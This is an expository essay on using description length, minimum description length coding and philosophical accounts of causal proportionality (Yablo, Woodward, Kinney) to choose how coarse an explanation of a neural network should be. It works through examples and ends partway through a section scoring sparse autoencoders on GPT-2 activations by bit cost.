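# Description length and compact proofs as criteria for preferring coarser explanations of neural networks

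## What makes one explanation of a network coarser or shorter than another

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. A training algorithm adjusts the network's numbers, often billions of them, until the outputs are good. Nobody writes the procedure the network follows, so researchers have to discover afterwards what computation those numbers carry out. The grain of an explanation is how finely it divides the network's states. A coarser explanation makes fewer distinctions and is usually easier to state but less exact.

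Two groups of researchers have tried to measure that tradeoff. One group counts the bits needed to state an explanation and correct its errors. The other turns an explanation into a mathematical proof of the network's accuracy, then compares the length of the proof with the strength of the result. Both approaches relate to what philosophers call proportionality, the requirement that a description of a cause include all the detail that matters to its effect and no more.

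### Weights, activations and features

A neural network is a function made of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The activations are the numbers computed inside the layers for a particular input. Each position in a layer is a unit, or neuron, which fires when its activation is above zero. A language model takes text split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next.

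Researchers can read a network's weights and activations to any precision they like. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares them to a physicist who knows the fundamental particles perfectly and can move each atom at will, but who might still be unable to forecast the weather. Part of the trouble is that individual weights and units are generally not the variables that matter to the computation. Researchers have to posit those variables, called features, and then look for them. Most use the word "feature" for a direction in the space of activations, that is, a weighted combination of units. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) uses it the same way. The paper says that each direction ideally corresponds to a single concept, but it does not guarantee that the directions its method finds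 are the true ones.

A mechanistic explanation is a claim that a network computes certain intermediate quantities in a certain order and gets its output from them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want such an explanation to be falsifiable, to refer to things that really exist in the network, to trace an unbroken causal chain from input to output, and to concern the network itself rather than the software around it. Not everyone has accepted these conditions, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

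Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches the network's internal computation. Some authors use the word for a match between outputs alone, a weaker property that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behavioural faithfulness. Two programs that sort a list by different methods agree on every output, so a description of the first is behaviourally faithful to the second but wrong about how it works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's stricter notion, explanatory faithfulness, is how closely the intermediate values an explanation predicts at each layer match the network's activations over some distribution of inputs.

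Causal abstraction makes the comparison of steps precise by mapping a network to a simpler causal model so that interventions on the two correspond. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a small example. The simpler model is a circuit with four binary inputs that checks whether the first two are equal, whether the last two are equal, and whether those two results agree. The network has four inputs, two layers of four units and one output. In the first layer, one unit computes the first input minus the second, its neighbour computes the second minus the first, and ReLU turns negative results into zero. With binary inputs, this pair of units can hold (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1). The mapping sends (0, 0) to "equal" and both other states to "unequal", which coarsens three states to two by discarding which input was larger. To count as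 an abstraction, the mapping must also satisfy a condition on interventions, such as forcing that pair of units to (0, 0) whatever the inputs. Running the network under an intervention i and translating its final state into the circuit's terms must give the same result as translating the intervention first and then running the circuit under it. This condition is written τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)), where L is the network, H is the circuit, τ translates states and ω translates interventions. The condition either holds or fails, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) objects that a yes-or-no test cannot capture how explanations vary in quality or completeness.

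Suppose someone asks how a network answers questions about geography. One possible reply is to hand over the weights, which are perfectly accurate and faithful because they are the network, but they are long and explain very little. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that a network storing b bits per weight has a description length proportional to b times the number of weights. A billion weights at 16 bits each therefore come to 16 billion bits. Another possible reply is that the network usually gets the answer right, which fits in a sentence but doesn't describe the mechanism. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) mentions an even emptier description, "a mathematical function", which is valid for any component of any network but trivial.

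A researcher who cares only about accuracy ends up with the list of weights, while caring only about brevity leads to a truism. Choosing a sensible explanation between these extremes requires penalizing length and error in the same unit.

### Counting the bits

Bits are a plausible measure of an explanation's length because regularity and compression go together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of an idealised pendulum. A long record of its positions can be compressed to one equation and the starting conditions, which are enough to reproduce the record or extend it. They also caution that a zip file is a compression, but zipping a document rarely helps anyone understand it. Good explanations may all be short, but shortness alone does not make an explanation good.

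Description length is the number of bits needed to transmit something under a stated code. Quinlan and Rivest (1989), in *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*, present the idea as a communication problem between two people. Both have a table that lists the outlook, temperature, humidity and wind for fourteen Saturday mornings. The sender's copy has one more column, which marks whether each morning was suitable for some unspecified activity, and the sender wants to transmit that column in as few bits as possible. Sending it outright takes 14 bits, one per morning. If a morning were suitable exactly when the humidity was high, the sender could transmit that rule instead, and it would take the same few bits however many mornings the table contained.

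The sender and receiver must agree on the code before either sees the data. Otherwise, as Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, they could devise a code in which the single symbol 1 stands for exactly that data, and the one-bit message would reveal no regularity. The code must also let the receiver tell where one codeword ends and the next begins. Prefix codes ensure this by never letting one codeword be the beginning of another. For example, if a, b and c have the codewords 0, 10 and 11, every string of codewords has only one reading, but if they have 0, 10 and 01, the string 010 could mean a then b, or c then a.

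Short codewords are scarce in a prefix code because no codeword can begin with another. If L(x) is the length of the codeword for x, the sum of 2^(−L(x)) over all x is at most 1 (the Kraft inequality), so shorter codewords for some messages mean longer ones for others. For any probability distribution P, there is a prefix code that uses −log₂ P(x) bits for x, up to rounding. Ignoring rounding, no prefix code has a shorter average length when messages occur with those probabilities. That average is the entropy of P, −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x). For example, if a occurs half the time and b and c a quarter of the time each, the code 0, 10, 11 averages 1.5 bits per letter, which equals the entropy. The ideal lengths are usually not whole numbers. Grünwald keeps the fractions, as do Quinlan and Rivest, because rounding adds at most one bit when a whole long message is encoded at once.

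A two-part code is a message with a hypothesis H first and then whatever the receiver needs to correct it to the data D. Its total length is

L(H) + L(D|H),

and the minimum description length rule, or MDL, is to choose the hypothesis for which this sum is smallest. Grünwald's standard illustration is fitting a curve to points on a graph. A straight line takes few bits to specify but may miss most of the points, so the corrections are expensive. For n points there is always a polynomial of degree n − 1 that passes through every one of them. It needs no corrections, but its coefficients use up the saving, and it tends to do badly on new points from the same source. The smallest sum usually belongs to some curve of moderate degree that fits well and imperfectly.

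L(D|H) is easier to define than L(H). If the hypothesis assigns probabilities to data, L(D|H) is −log₂ P(D|H), with little room for argument. Developers of language models already minimise a version of this quantity, because cross-entropy loss, the usual training objective, is the length of the correct answer in a code built from the model's own predictions, as Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. For L(H), Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can be very long under one code and quite short under another, which risks making the procedure arbitrary. Statisticians have since developed one-part codes that largely avoid this problem for well-behaved families of models. Explanations of neural networks do not form such a family, and there is no agreed code for everything one might tell a person about a circuit.

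Gauderis and colleagues apply the two-part sum to interpretability by treating the network's own function as the data and the explanation as the hypothesis. L(H) is then the complexity of the explanation, and L(D|H) measures its unfaithfulness as the number of bits needed to correct it until it matches the network. They point out that a scientist with noisy measurements uses the sum of the two terms to decide which part of the data is worth fitting, whereas an interpretability researcher has the exact network and no noise, and so does not have to add the two terms. The researcher can instead fix how much error is acceptable and look for the simplest explanation within that limit.

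This is the lossy version of the problem, the subject of rate-distortion theory. Distortion is a measure of how far the reconstruction that an explanation allows departs from the thing it explains. Given a tolerance ε, the task is to find

the smallest L(H) such that distortion(H) < ε.

Ayonrinde and colleagues define the minimal description length of a set of activations this way. They measure distortion either as the error in reconstructing the activations or as the damage to the network's predictions when the reconstruction replaces the original. Gauderis and colleagues apply the limit on distortion to each component of the network separately, so an explanation must contain enough detail for someone to rebuild every component it covers to within ε. This rules out "a mathematical function" as an explanation, because it is too vague to rebuild any component from.

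Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the tolerance and the distortion measure both depend on what the explanation is for: someone who wants a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs more precision than someone who wants to nudge a model's behaviour. The mathematics does not determine the tolerance or the measure. They cite Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and add that one also has to choose the metric that defines precision.

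### A unit with 64 possible inputs

In a hypothetical example, a unit receives one of 64 tokens, numbered 0 to 63. It fires for tokens 32 to 63, except that it also fires for token 7 and does not fire for token 50. The sender must transmit 64 yes-or-no facts, one per token, to a receiver who knows the numbering but nothing about the unit.

A lookup table spends one bit on each token. It costs 64 bits and has no errors.

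Under a threshold rule, the unit fires from token t upwards. The threshold t can be any whole number from 0 to 64, where 64 means that the unit never fires, so stating it takes log₂ 65, or 6.02 bits. With t = 32, the rule is wrong about tokens 7 and 50. These errors can be corrected with Quinlan and Rivest's exception code, which gives the number of exceptions and then identifies them. The number can also be anything from 0 to 64, so it takes another 6.02 bits. Identifying the two tokens among C(64, 2) = 2,016 possible pairs takes log₂ 2,016, or 10.98 bits. The total is 23.0 bits, a little over a third of the table.

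"Always fires" is coarser still. Choosing between "always" and "never" takes one bit, but the rule is wrong about 32 tokens (token 50 and every token below 32 except token 7). Stating the number of exceptions takes 6.02 bits as before, and picking out 32 tokens from 64 takes log₂ C(64, 32), or 60.67 bits. The total is 67.7 bits, which is longer than the table.

| Explanation | Bits for the hypothesis | Tokens it gets wrong | Bits for the corrections | Total bits |
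|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 64.0 | 0 | 0 | 64.0 |
| Fires from token 32 upwards | 6.0 | 2 | 17.0 | 23.0 |
| Always fires | 1.0 | 32 | 66.7 | 67.7 |

Each message also needs a short prefix to tell the receiver whether a table, a threshold or a constant follows. These figures exclude the prefix because it can have the same length in all three cases, so it doesn't change the ranking of the messages by length.

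With k exceptions, the threshold rule takes 12.04 + log₂ C(64, k) bits to state. The first exception adds 6 bits, the second adds about 5, and later ones add less and less, because each multiplies the number of possible sets of exceptions by a smaller factor. The rule is still slightly shorter than the table at 18 exceptions, where the total is 63.7 bits, but longer at 19, where it is 65.0 bits. The rule can therefore still be the best short explanation of a unit that breaks it for more than a quarter of its inputs, though by then the rule saves almost nothing.

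A coarser hypothesis can require a longer message, and equally coarse hypotheses can differ greatly in length. "Always fires" makes the fewest distinctions of the three but has the longest complete message, because the sender has to transmit all the detail it leaves out as corrections. The threshold splits the tokens into two groups of 32 and takes 6.02 bits to state. An arbitrary split into two groups of 32 makes just as many distinctions but takes 60.67 bits, because the sender has to specify which tokens belong to which group.

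The threshold rule is short because sender and receiver share a numbering of the tokens. If they had agreed on a random order instead, the 32 tokens that activate the unit would be scattered through the list, and the best threshold would leave 18 or fewer exceptions in only about one shuffle out of 500. The unit would behave the same but would no longer have this short explanation. In a real vocabulary, the numbering is mostly an arbitrary result of how engineers built the token list, so a short rule would have to refer to something else that both parties know, such as which tokens are verbs.

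In the lossy version, the description length of the same unit depends on how much error the receiver can tolerate. If two wrong tokens out of 64 are acceptable, the sender can drop the corrections and transmit the bare threshold in 6.02 bits. If only one is acceptable, the sender has to name one of the exceptions, and the message grows to 18.0 bits. If half the tokens can be wrong, the sender can transmit "always fires" in a single bit. The choice of distortion measure matters as much as the tolerance. Two errors in 64 is about 3 per cent if every token counts equally, but if token 50 were the word "the", the bare threshold would be wrong far more often than that on ordinary English text.

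Geiger and colleagues also consider whether to keep the exceptions, but in causal terms. They imagine a network that a simple circuit describes correctly except on one input, and a second circuit that includes the exception and describes the network perfectly. By their definition, the network strictly implements only the second. They allow that the first may still be more explanatory, perhaps because the larger system tends to correct the odd output as an error, or perhaps because people who ascribe simpler algorithms predict better in general. Description length does not decide between those reasons, but it measures how many bits are needed to specify the exception. The tolerance determines whether the sender has to include those bits.

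We can measure how short an explanation is by counting bits, or by how much computation someone needs to check the network's behaviour using the explanation. The length of a proof measures that computation.

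## How philosophers define and measure proportionality

Every science except fundamental physics leaves out physical detail, and many philosophers think this sometimes makes its explanations better. Brian Weatherson named the search for the right amount of detail the Goldilocks problem. Kinney (2018), in *Getting the Details Just Right*, illustrates it with a patient called Jones who has lung cancer. His doctors could say that he smoked, that he smoked a certain number of cigarettes, or that he smoked one at 8pm on 1 June 1972, another at 2pm the next day, and so on through his life. Nobody wants the full list, but choosing between the first two explanations is harder.

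### The pigeon and the screening-off test

Discussions of proportionality usually start with Stephen Yablo's 1992 paper "Mental Causation", in which a pigeon named Sophie has learned to peck at red things of any shade and at nothing else. She pecks at a scarlet target. The question is whether the target's being red or its being scarlet caused the peck. Philosophers call red a determinable and scarlet one of its determinates, because scarlet is a more specific way of being red.

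Yablo used a counterfactual test to judge whether a cause is proportional to its effect. A property C screens off a more specific property C* from an effect E if E would still have occurred had C been present without C*. Rubenstein, in *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, writes this as (C & ~C*) > E, where ">" means "if the first had been the case, the second would have been". E requires C if none of C's determinables (less specific versions of C) screens C off. C is enough for E if C screens off all its determinates (more specific versions of C). C is proportional to E if it meets both conditions.

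Had the target been red but not scarlet, such as crimson, Sophie would still have pecked. Red therefore screens off scarlet, and the pecking does not require scarlet. Had the target been coloured but not red, it might have been green, and she would not have pecked. Being coloured fails to screen off red, as does every other property broader than red in this example, so the pecking requires red. Red is also enough, because had the target been red but not a given shade, it would have been another shade of red, and Sophie would still have pecked. Red is therefore proportional to the pecking, while scarlet is too narrow and being coloured is too broad.

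Yablo concluded that the target's redness caused the pecking and that its being scarlet did not. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober objected in 2012 that this rules out too many causes. In their example, Y depends on X and equals 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. If X is 3, it is hard to deny that this caused Y to be 6, even though 22 would have had the same result. In a more familiar case that Rubenstein discusses, it seems true that Socrates died because he drank hemlock, even though "some poison" is more general and would have had the same result. In *Proportionality*, Woodward accepts Shapiro and Sober's point and treats proportionality as a virtue that causal claims can have to varying degrees, not as a condition for their truth.

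### Woodward's condition and the falling picture

James Woodward is the best-known defender of interventionism. On this theory, one variable causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second. An intervention is an idealised manipulation that affects the second variable only through the first.

Woodward's 2010 condition, quoted with minor cuts in Gebharter and Eronen's *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation* (2023), has two parts. A causal claim should convey accurate information about the conditions under which the effect takes each of its possible values. It should also convey only that information, so the cause should not have alternative values that make no difference to the effect. A colour variable with separate values for scarlet and crimson violates the second part, because Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at red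 things, pecks at both.

Woodward later dropped the second half. In the newer version, a causal claim can go wrong by falsity (asserting a dependence that does not exist) or by omission (leaving out one that does). "Sophie pecked because the target was coloured" is false because it implies that she would peck at green. "Sophie pecked because the target was scarlet" omits that she would also peck at crimson.

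Hitchcock, in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, uses a falling picture to show how much this version permits. A hook can hold 20 pounds. Someone hangs a 32-pound picture on it, and the picture falls. Yablo's test accepts "it weighed more than 20 pounds" as the cause and rejects "it weighed 32 pounds". But an explanation can also have two parts:

W = 32

F = g(W), where g(w) is 1 if w is greater than 20 and 0 otherwise.

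W is the weight in pounds, and F is 1 if the picture falls and 0 if it stays up. The first line gives the actual weight, and the second gives how falling depends on weight, for every possible weight. This explanation contains nothing false and omits no dependence, so it fully satisfies Woodward's later condition even though it cites the exact weight. An explanation with a coarser variable W*, which is 1 above 20 pounds and 0 otherwise, satisfies the condition equally well, so the condition permits the coarse variable but does not require it.

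Hitchcock often prefers the finer variable, here the picture's exact weight, because it also affects the cost of posting the picture, whether he can lift it, and whether a 40-pound hook would hold it. One fine variable serves for all these effects, whereas a model with proportional causes would need a different coarse variable for each. Woodward accepts this in his reply to Hitchcock but still defends allowing an explanation to stop at the coarser variable. Once we know that the weight is over 20 pounds, the exact figure tells us nothing more about whether the picture falls. Similarly, someone who explains the pressure of a thin gas by its temperature and volume need not add the positions of its molecules. Woodward suggests judging the grain of whole families of variables together, since a variable can be too fine for one effect and right for several.

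### Too little abstraction or too much

Franklin-Hall (2016) argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* that interventionist criteria either fail to favour high-level explanations or favour nearly empty ones. Comparing red with scarlet requires stating the alternatives to each. Suppose the high-level variable has the values red and non-red, and the low-level variable has the values scarlet and cyan. Changing the target from scarlet to cyan stops the pecking, just as changing it from red to non-red does. The values of both variables correspond one to one with pecking and not pecking, so Woodward's 2010 condition gives no reason to prefer red. The same kind of low-level variable can be constructed for any event that has a cause, by pairing the exact state that preceded the event with some exact state that would have prevented it.

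An obvious repair is to require exhaustivity, meaning that the values of the cause cover every circumstance that could bring about the effect or its absence, but this can make explanations uninformative. Scarlet and cyan leave out crimson and purple, so red and non-red do better. But Sophie might also peck if someone gave her food, tickled her chin or stimulated her cerebellum with electricity. The exhaustive cause is then "a red target, or food, or tickling, or electrical stimulation", with "none of these" as the alternative. Similarly, an ecologist could not explain a shortage of rabbits by a rise in the number of foxes. The ecologist would have to cite "foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or rabbit influenza, or an earthquake that collapsed the warrens", without saying which of these happened.

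Franklin-Hall then tries to use stability to limit this generality. A causal relationship is more stable if it depends on fewer background conditions. Red targets work only in adequate light, while food might need moving air to carry its smell. The long list depends on all these conditions, so it is less stable than red alone. But interventionists place almost no restrictions on what counts as a variable, so someone can write the conditions into the list, as in "a red target in adequate light, or food in moving air, and so on". The new variable is exhaustive, lines up one to one with the effect and has no background conditions left, but it is even less like anything a scientist would offer.

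Another defence appeals to exclusivity, the requirement that the alternatives within a variable rule each other out. Shades can belong to one variable because a target cannot be both scarlet and crimson all over. Colour and tickling should be separate variables because someone can tickle Sophie while showing her a red target. If each variable must also be exhaustive, scarlet/cyan fails because it omits other colours, and the long list fails because it combines things that can happen together. Franklin-Hall considers a network of separate variables and objects that if only the network as a whole must be exhaustive, one containing scarlet/cyan will do as well as one containing red/non-red. Requiring each variable to be exhaustive on its own avoids that objection, but someone still has to justify the variable's range, which treats other colours, and not other ways to make a pigeon peck, as the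 alternatives to red.

Causal feature learning, a method from computer vision research, takes the range as given. It starts with a space of fine-grained states and constructs a coarser variable by grouping two states x₁ and x₂ exactly when

P(Y | do(x₁)) = P(Y | do(x₂)),

where Y is the effect and do(x) means an intervention that sets the state to x. If the states are hues and Y is pecking, the method produces two groups, red and non-red. No coarser variable preserves all the information about the effect. The condition is strict when causes only change the odds, however. If Sophie pecked at 70 per cent of scarlet targets and 69 per cent of crimson ones, they would fall into separate groups.

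### Scoring the match between cause and effect

Gebharter and Eronen use entropy to turn Woodward's 2010 condition into a number. If C is the cause and E the effect, H(E|C) is the average uncertainty about the effect that remains after an intervention on the cause, and H(C|E) is the average uncertainty about the cause for someone who knows the effect. Dividing their sum by the joint entropy gives

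V = [H(E|C) + H(C|E)] / H(C,E).

A lower V means a more proportional cause. It is 0 when cause and effect correspond one to one and 1 when they are unrelated. Gebharter and Eronen also calculate specificity, the share of the uncertainty about the effect that the cause removes:

S = [H(E) − H(E|C)] / H(E).

The numerator of S is the mutual information between cause and effect, the average number of bits that learning the cause provides about the effect.

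Suppose Sophie sees scarlet, crimson, cyan and green targets equally often and pecks only at the scarlet and crimson ones. Whether she pecks then carries one bit of information.

| Description of the cause | H(E\|C) | H(C\|E) | V | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of the four colours | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Red or non-red | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Scarlet or non-scarlet | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Coloured (always true) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

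V matches Yablo's verdict, while the full list of colours and the red/non-red division score the same on S. The scarlet/cyan division would also get a perfect V of 0 if we counted only scarlet and cyan targets, so Franklin-Hall's objection also applies to the formula unless we fix the range of targets in advance.

Now suppose Sophie is less reliable and pecks at 50 per cent of scarlet targets, 80 per cent of crimson ones and 20 per cent of the others. These probabilities come from one of Gebharter and Eronen's examples. Red/non-red has a V of 0.915 and the four colours have a V of 0.931, so the coarser cause is still slightly more proportional. But its specificity is 0.16, compared with 0.20 for the four colours, because it groups scarlet and crimson together even though Sophie pecks at them at different rates.

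Gebharter and Eronen argue that nobody can tell without measurement whether a higher-level cause, such as a mental state, is more proportional than the brain state that realises it. Peter Menzies and Christian List had argued that higher-level causes usually are more proportional, because it rarely matters how the brain realises a mental state. Gebharter and Eronen reply that this is not guaranteed if two realisations of the same mental state lead to its effect with even slightly different probabilities, such as 0.7 and 0.69. They expect such small differences to be common in something as complicated as a brain.

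The second limit is that a higher-level cause can never have greater specificity than its lower-level counterpart. The lower-level state fixes the higher-level one, so it provides at least as much information about the effect. Gebharter and Eronen conclude that higher-level causes add no causal influence. Higher-level explanations can at best equal lower-level ones if we judge explanations by how many questions they answer about what would have happened under different conditions. That result depends heavily on the standard. Adding detail can never reduce S, so judging explanations by S assumes that irrelevant detail does no harm. Gebharter and Eronen also set aside the practical advantages of higher-level explanations, such as being easier to compute or remember.

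### The value of the missing detail

Philosophers often assume that more proportional causes give more abstract, and therefore deeper, explanations. Kinney (2019), in *On the explanatory depth and pragmatic value of coarse-grained, probabilistic, causal explanations*, argues that this does not always hold for probabilistic causes. Kinney and Lombrozo's *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* gives a hypothetical example in which smoking 20 Marlboro cigarettes a day for ten years carries a slightly higher risk of lung cancer than smoking 20 of another brand. If we measure proportionality by mutual information, as some philosophers have proposed, a variable that includes the brand is more proportional than one that only distinguishes smokers from non-smokers, even though it is less abstract. Yet someone who wants to avoid lung cancer may reasonably ignore the brand and just not smoke.

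Kinney's alternative is to ask what the detail is worth to a particular person with a particular decision to make. The value of learning C before acting is

VOI(C) = Σ p(c) max E[u | a, c] − max E[u | a],

where u is the person's utility, a is an action and each maximum is over the available actions. The first term is the average result of choosing the best action after learning C, and the second is the result of choosing without that knowledge. On Kinney's view, an explanation has the right grain for someone if it contains all the information that person would pay for and none that they consider worthless.

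Kinney's example is a life-insurance agent, and some invented figures show how the measure works. Half the applicants do not smoke, a quarter smoke lightly and a quarter smoke heavily. Their chances of developing lung cancer are 1, 10 and 20 per cent respectively. A policy earns £100 and pays £2,000 to anyone who develops the disease, so the expected profit is £80 on a non-smoker, −£100 on a light smoker and −£300 on a heavy smoker. An agent who doesn't know which applicants smoke would lose £60 on the average policy, so she sells none and makes nothing. If she learns who smokes, she sells only to non-smokers and makes an average of £40 per applicant, so the information is worth £40 per applicant. Learning how much each person smokes would not change her decisions, so the finer variable is worth the same amount.

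With a payout of £800, the expected profit is £92 from a non-smoker, £20 from a light smoker and −£60 from a heavy smoker. An agent with no information now sells to everyone and averages £36 per applicant. An agent who knows only who smokes refuses all smokers and averages £46, so the coarse variable is now worth £10. An agent who knows how much each applicant smokes also sells to the light smokers and averages £51, so the fine variable is worth £15. Replacing the amount smoked with "smoker" loses about 0.007 bits of information about cancer at either payout, but it lowers the average profit only at the smaller payout, by £5 per applicant.

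This measure gives definite answers for probabilistic causes, but only after someone has specified a decision and its payoffs. Woodward does not want proportionality to depend on individual interests, and Franklin-Hall describes an account of explanatory superiority that is more than practical as a kind of "Holy Grail" for philosophy of science. Kinney does not think such an account is worth looking for. A 2025 account also makes the audience central by basing its theory of explanation on how people convey information in conversation.

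### Do people trade detail for brevity?

Kinney and Lombrozo (2024), in *Building compressed causal models of the world*, tested whether people make this sort of trade. They measure the information lost by replacing a causal variable C with a coarser version Ĉ as

L = I(C;E) − I(Ĉ;E), with I(C;E) = Σ q(c) p(e|do(c)) log₂ [p(e|do(c)) / p(e)].

Here q(c) is the probability of each intervention on C, and the sum covers every combination of cause and effect. Kinney and Lombrozo prove that L equals the value of the lost information for someone whose only aim is to predict the effect and whose predictions are scored by a particular logarithmic rule. L and the value of the lost information can differ for someone with other aims, as they do for the insurance agent.

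In the first experiment, 450 people read about tests on an invented insect, mushroom or rock. In the insect version, scientists raised larvae in tanks that were warm or cold and humid or dry. Blue wings developed in 1 per cent of larvae in cold tanks and 70 per cent of those in warm, dry tanks. The figure for warm, humid tanks was 70, 85 or 98 per cent, depending on the participant. Participants rated how good it would be to include various claims in a summary, including that a warm tank causes blue wings and that a warm, humid tank causes blue wings.

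When the figure is 85 per cent, the average for warm tanks is 77.5 per cent. The full variable then carries about 0.55 bits of information about wing colour and the coarse one about 0.54, so using the coarse one loses roughly 0.01 bits. The loss is 0 when the figure is 70 per cent and 0.06 bits when it is 98 per cent.

Participants rated the short claim higher on average than the detailed claim when it lost no information. At a loss of 0.01 bits the ratings did not differ significantly, and at 0.06 bits participants preferred the detailed claim. Across these three conditions, the share who rated the short claim strictly higher fell from 36 per cent to 21 and then 10. In a second experiment, 483 people rated the short claim before seeing the detailed ones. The share who rated the short claim strictly higher fell from 39 per cent at no loss to 10 per cent at 0.04 bits and 2 per cent at 0.11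 bits.

A rival explanation is that people prefer causes with higher contrast, meaning a larger gap between the effect's probability with the cause and without it. Kinney and Lombrozo's third experiment, with 458 people, used scenarios in which the two theories predicted different preferences. When contrast favoured the short claim equally but information loss differed, preferences followed information loss. Three more experiments introduced decisions, such as which headache medicines a pharmacy should stock. The results fitted the prediction that people accept a lossy description when the missing detail would not affect their choice.

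The evidence for a trade-off is good, but it concerns averages. Even when the short claim lost no information, fewer than four in ten participants strictly preferred it. The statistical model explained about 8 per cent of the variation in preferences between the short and detailed claims in the first experiment and 21 per cent in the second. The experiments also tested general claims about kinds of event, whereas Sophie's peck and the picture's fall are single events. Kinney and Lombrozo cite earlier work in which people explaining single events preferred concrete detail even when it did not help to predict the effect. Woodward knew of no study that had asked people about the pigeon example.

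Kinney and Lombrozo also quantify the information lost, but not the compression gained. They count one variable as more compressed than another only if it merges some of the other's values. Unlike a two-part code, their theory therefore has no common unit for information loss and compression.

### Four tests for a quantitative criterion

These cases suggest four tests for any numerical criterion of proportionality.

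1. It should reject irrelevant detail. Dividing red into scarlet and crimson should worsen the score if Sophie treats them alike. V passes. Mutual information and S produce a tie, so anyone who uses them needs an extra rule for choosing the coarser of two equally informative causes.

2. It should reject the loss of relevant detail. "Coloured" should score worse than "red", and the penalty should be larger when the merged states differ more in their effects. V, S and mutual information all rank "red" above "coloured". But V still favours merging scarlet and crimson when Sophie pecks at 50 per cent of one and 80 per cent of the other, which is a large difference to ignore.

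3. It should avoid empty explanations. A list of every circumstance in which Sophie would peck settles whether she pecks, so V, S and mutual information all give it a perfect score. A criterion can exclude it by restricting which variables are eligible or by charging for the length of the list.

4. It should handle probabilistic cases. A difference between 70 and 69 per cent should not automatically require a finer description, and the criterion should specify how large a difference matters and for what purpose. Causal feature learning fails this test if it insists on exact equality. Kinney's measure passes once someone has supplied the decision and the payoffs.

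## Sparse autoencoders scored by description length

A criterion that penalizes length can reject an explanation that merely lists every case. Ayonrinde and colleagues apply such a criterion to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), where very long lists are a practical problem. An SAE is a small network that researchers train to find the features inside a larger one.

At any given layer, a network's activations for one token form a vector x. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, this vector has 768 numbers. An SAE's encoder converts x into D feature activations z₁ to z_D, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds an approximation,

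x̂ = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ,

where each dᵢ is a direction in the space of activations and b is a constant vector. The D directions make up the dictionary, which usually has many more entries than x has numbers. L0 is the average number of nonzero zᵢ per token. Training reduces the squared error between x and x̂, along with a penalty that keeps most of the zᵢ at zero.

Developers have mostly judged SAEs by the error they reach at a given L0, on the assumption that a description with fewer active features is easier to interpret. Minimizing L0 at a fixed error breaks that assumption. Adding a dictionary entry for a combination of two features replaces two active features with one, so widening the dictionary keeps lowering L0. Eventually every activation vector in the data has its own entry, L0 is 1, and encoding a vector means looking up a stored example. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) likewise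 warn in *SAEBench* that an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly and still offer no insight into the model.

### Sending activations to a friend

Ayonrinde and colleagues' alternative starts with a communication problem. Someone wants to send a network's activations to a friend, who must recover them to within a tolerance ε. The sender transmits the feature activations for every token, plus one copy of the decoder that converts them back. In the terms of a two-part code, the decoder is the hypothesis, and the feature activations are what the receiver needs to recover the data with it. The best SAE at tolerance ε is the one that minimises

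DL(z) + DL(decoder), subject to Loss(x, x̂) < ε,

where DL is description length in bits and Loss is the distortion. Because the sender transmits the decoder only once, Ayonrinde and colleagues assume that there is enough data to make its cost per token negligible, and they drop that term.

In practice, researchers use the method to choose among SAEs they have already trained. They set the tolerance ε, train SAEs of various widths and sparsities that meet it, and round the feature activations as coarsely as it allows. The entropy of a feature's rounded values is the average number of bits needed to encode it per token. A feature that is always either on or off needs at most one bit, while a feature with many common values needs more. The researchers add up the bits for all the features in each SAE and choose the SAE with the smallest total.

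A powerful nonlinear autoencoder could probably compress the activations further, but then the meaning of one feature might depend on the values of all the others. With D features there are 2^D possible combinations, and people can hold only a few concepts in mind at once. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement called independent additivity. The explanation of a set of feature activations must be the sum of the explanations of the individual features:

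E(z) = Σ E(zᵢ).

Different kinds of explanation add in different ways. Adjectives add when we string them together, as in "big blue bouncy ball", and the outputs of a linear decoder add as vectors. The requirement also determines how to count bits: the description length of the whole set must be the sum of the lengths of the features, each coded separately. The requirement comes from a view about how people understand things, and the MDL rule doesn't imply it.

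### The price of a GPT-2 activation

A sender who knows nothing about how often each feature fires can still use a simple code. Each active feature costs B bits for its value and log₂ D bits to say which of the D features it is, so

DL ≲ L0 (B + log₂ D).

Naming each active feature takes more bits in a wider dictionary, but a lower L0 means fewer features to name. The shortest description therefore usually lies somewhere between a small dictionary with many active features and a very large dictionary with one active feature.

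Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the formula to an SAE that Joseph Bloom trained on layer 8 of GPT-2. The SAE has 25,000 features, of which 65 are active on average. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow 7 bits for each value, so the description length is 65 × (7 + 14.61), or about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 activations directly, also at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits.

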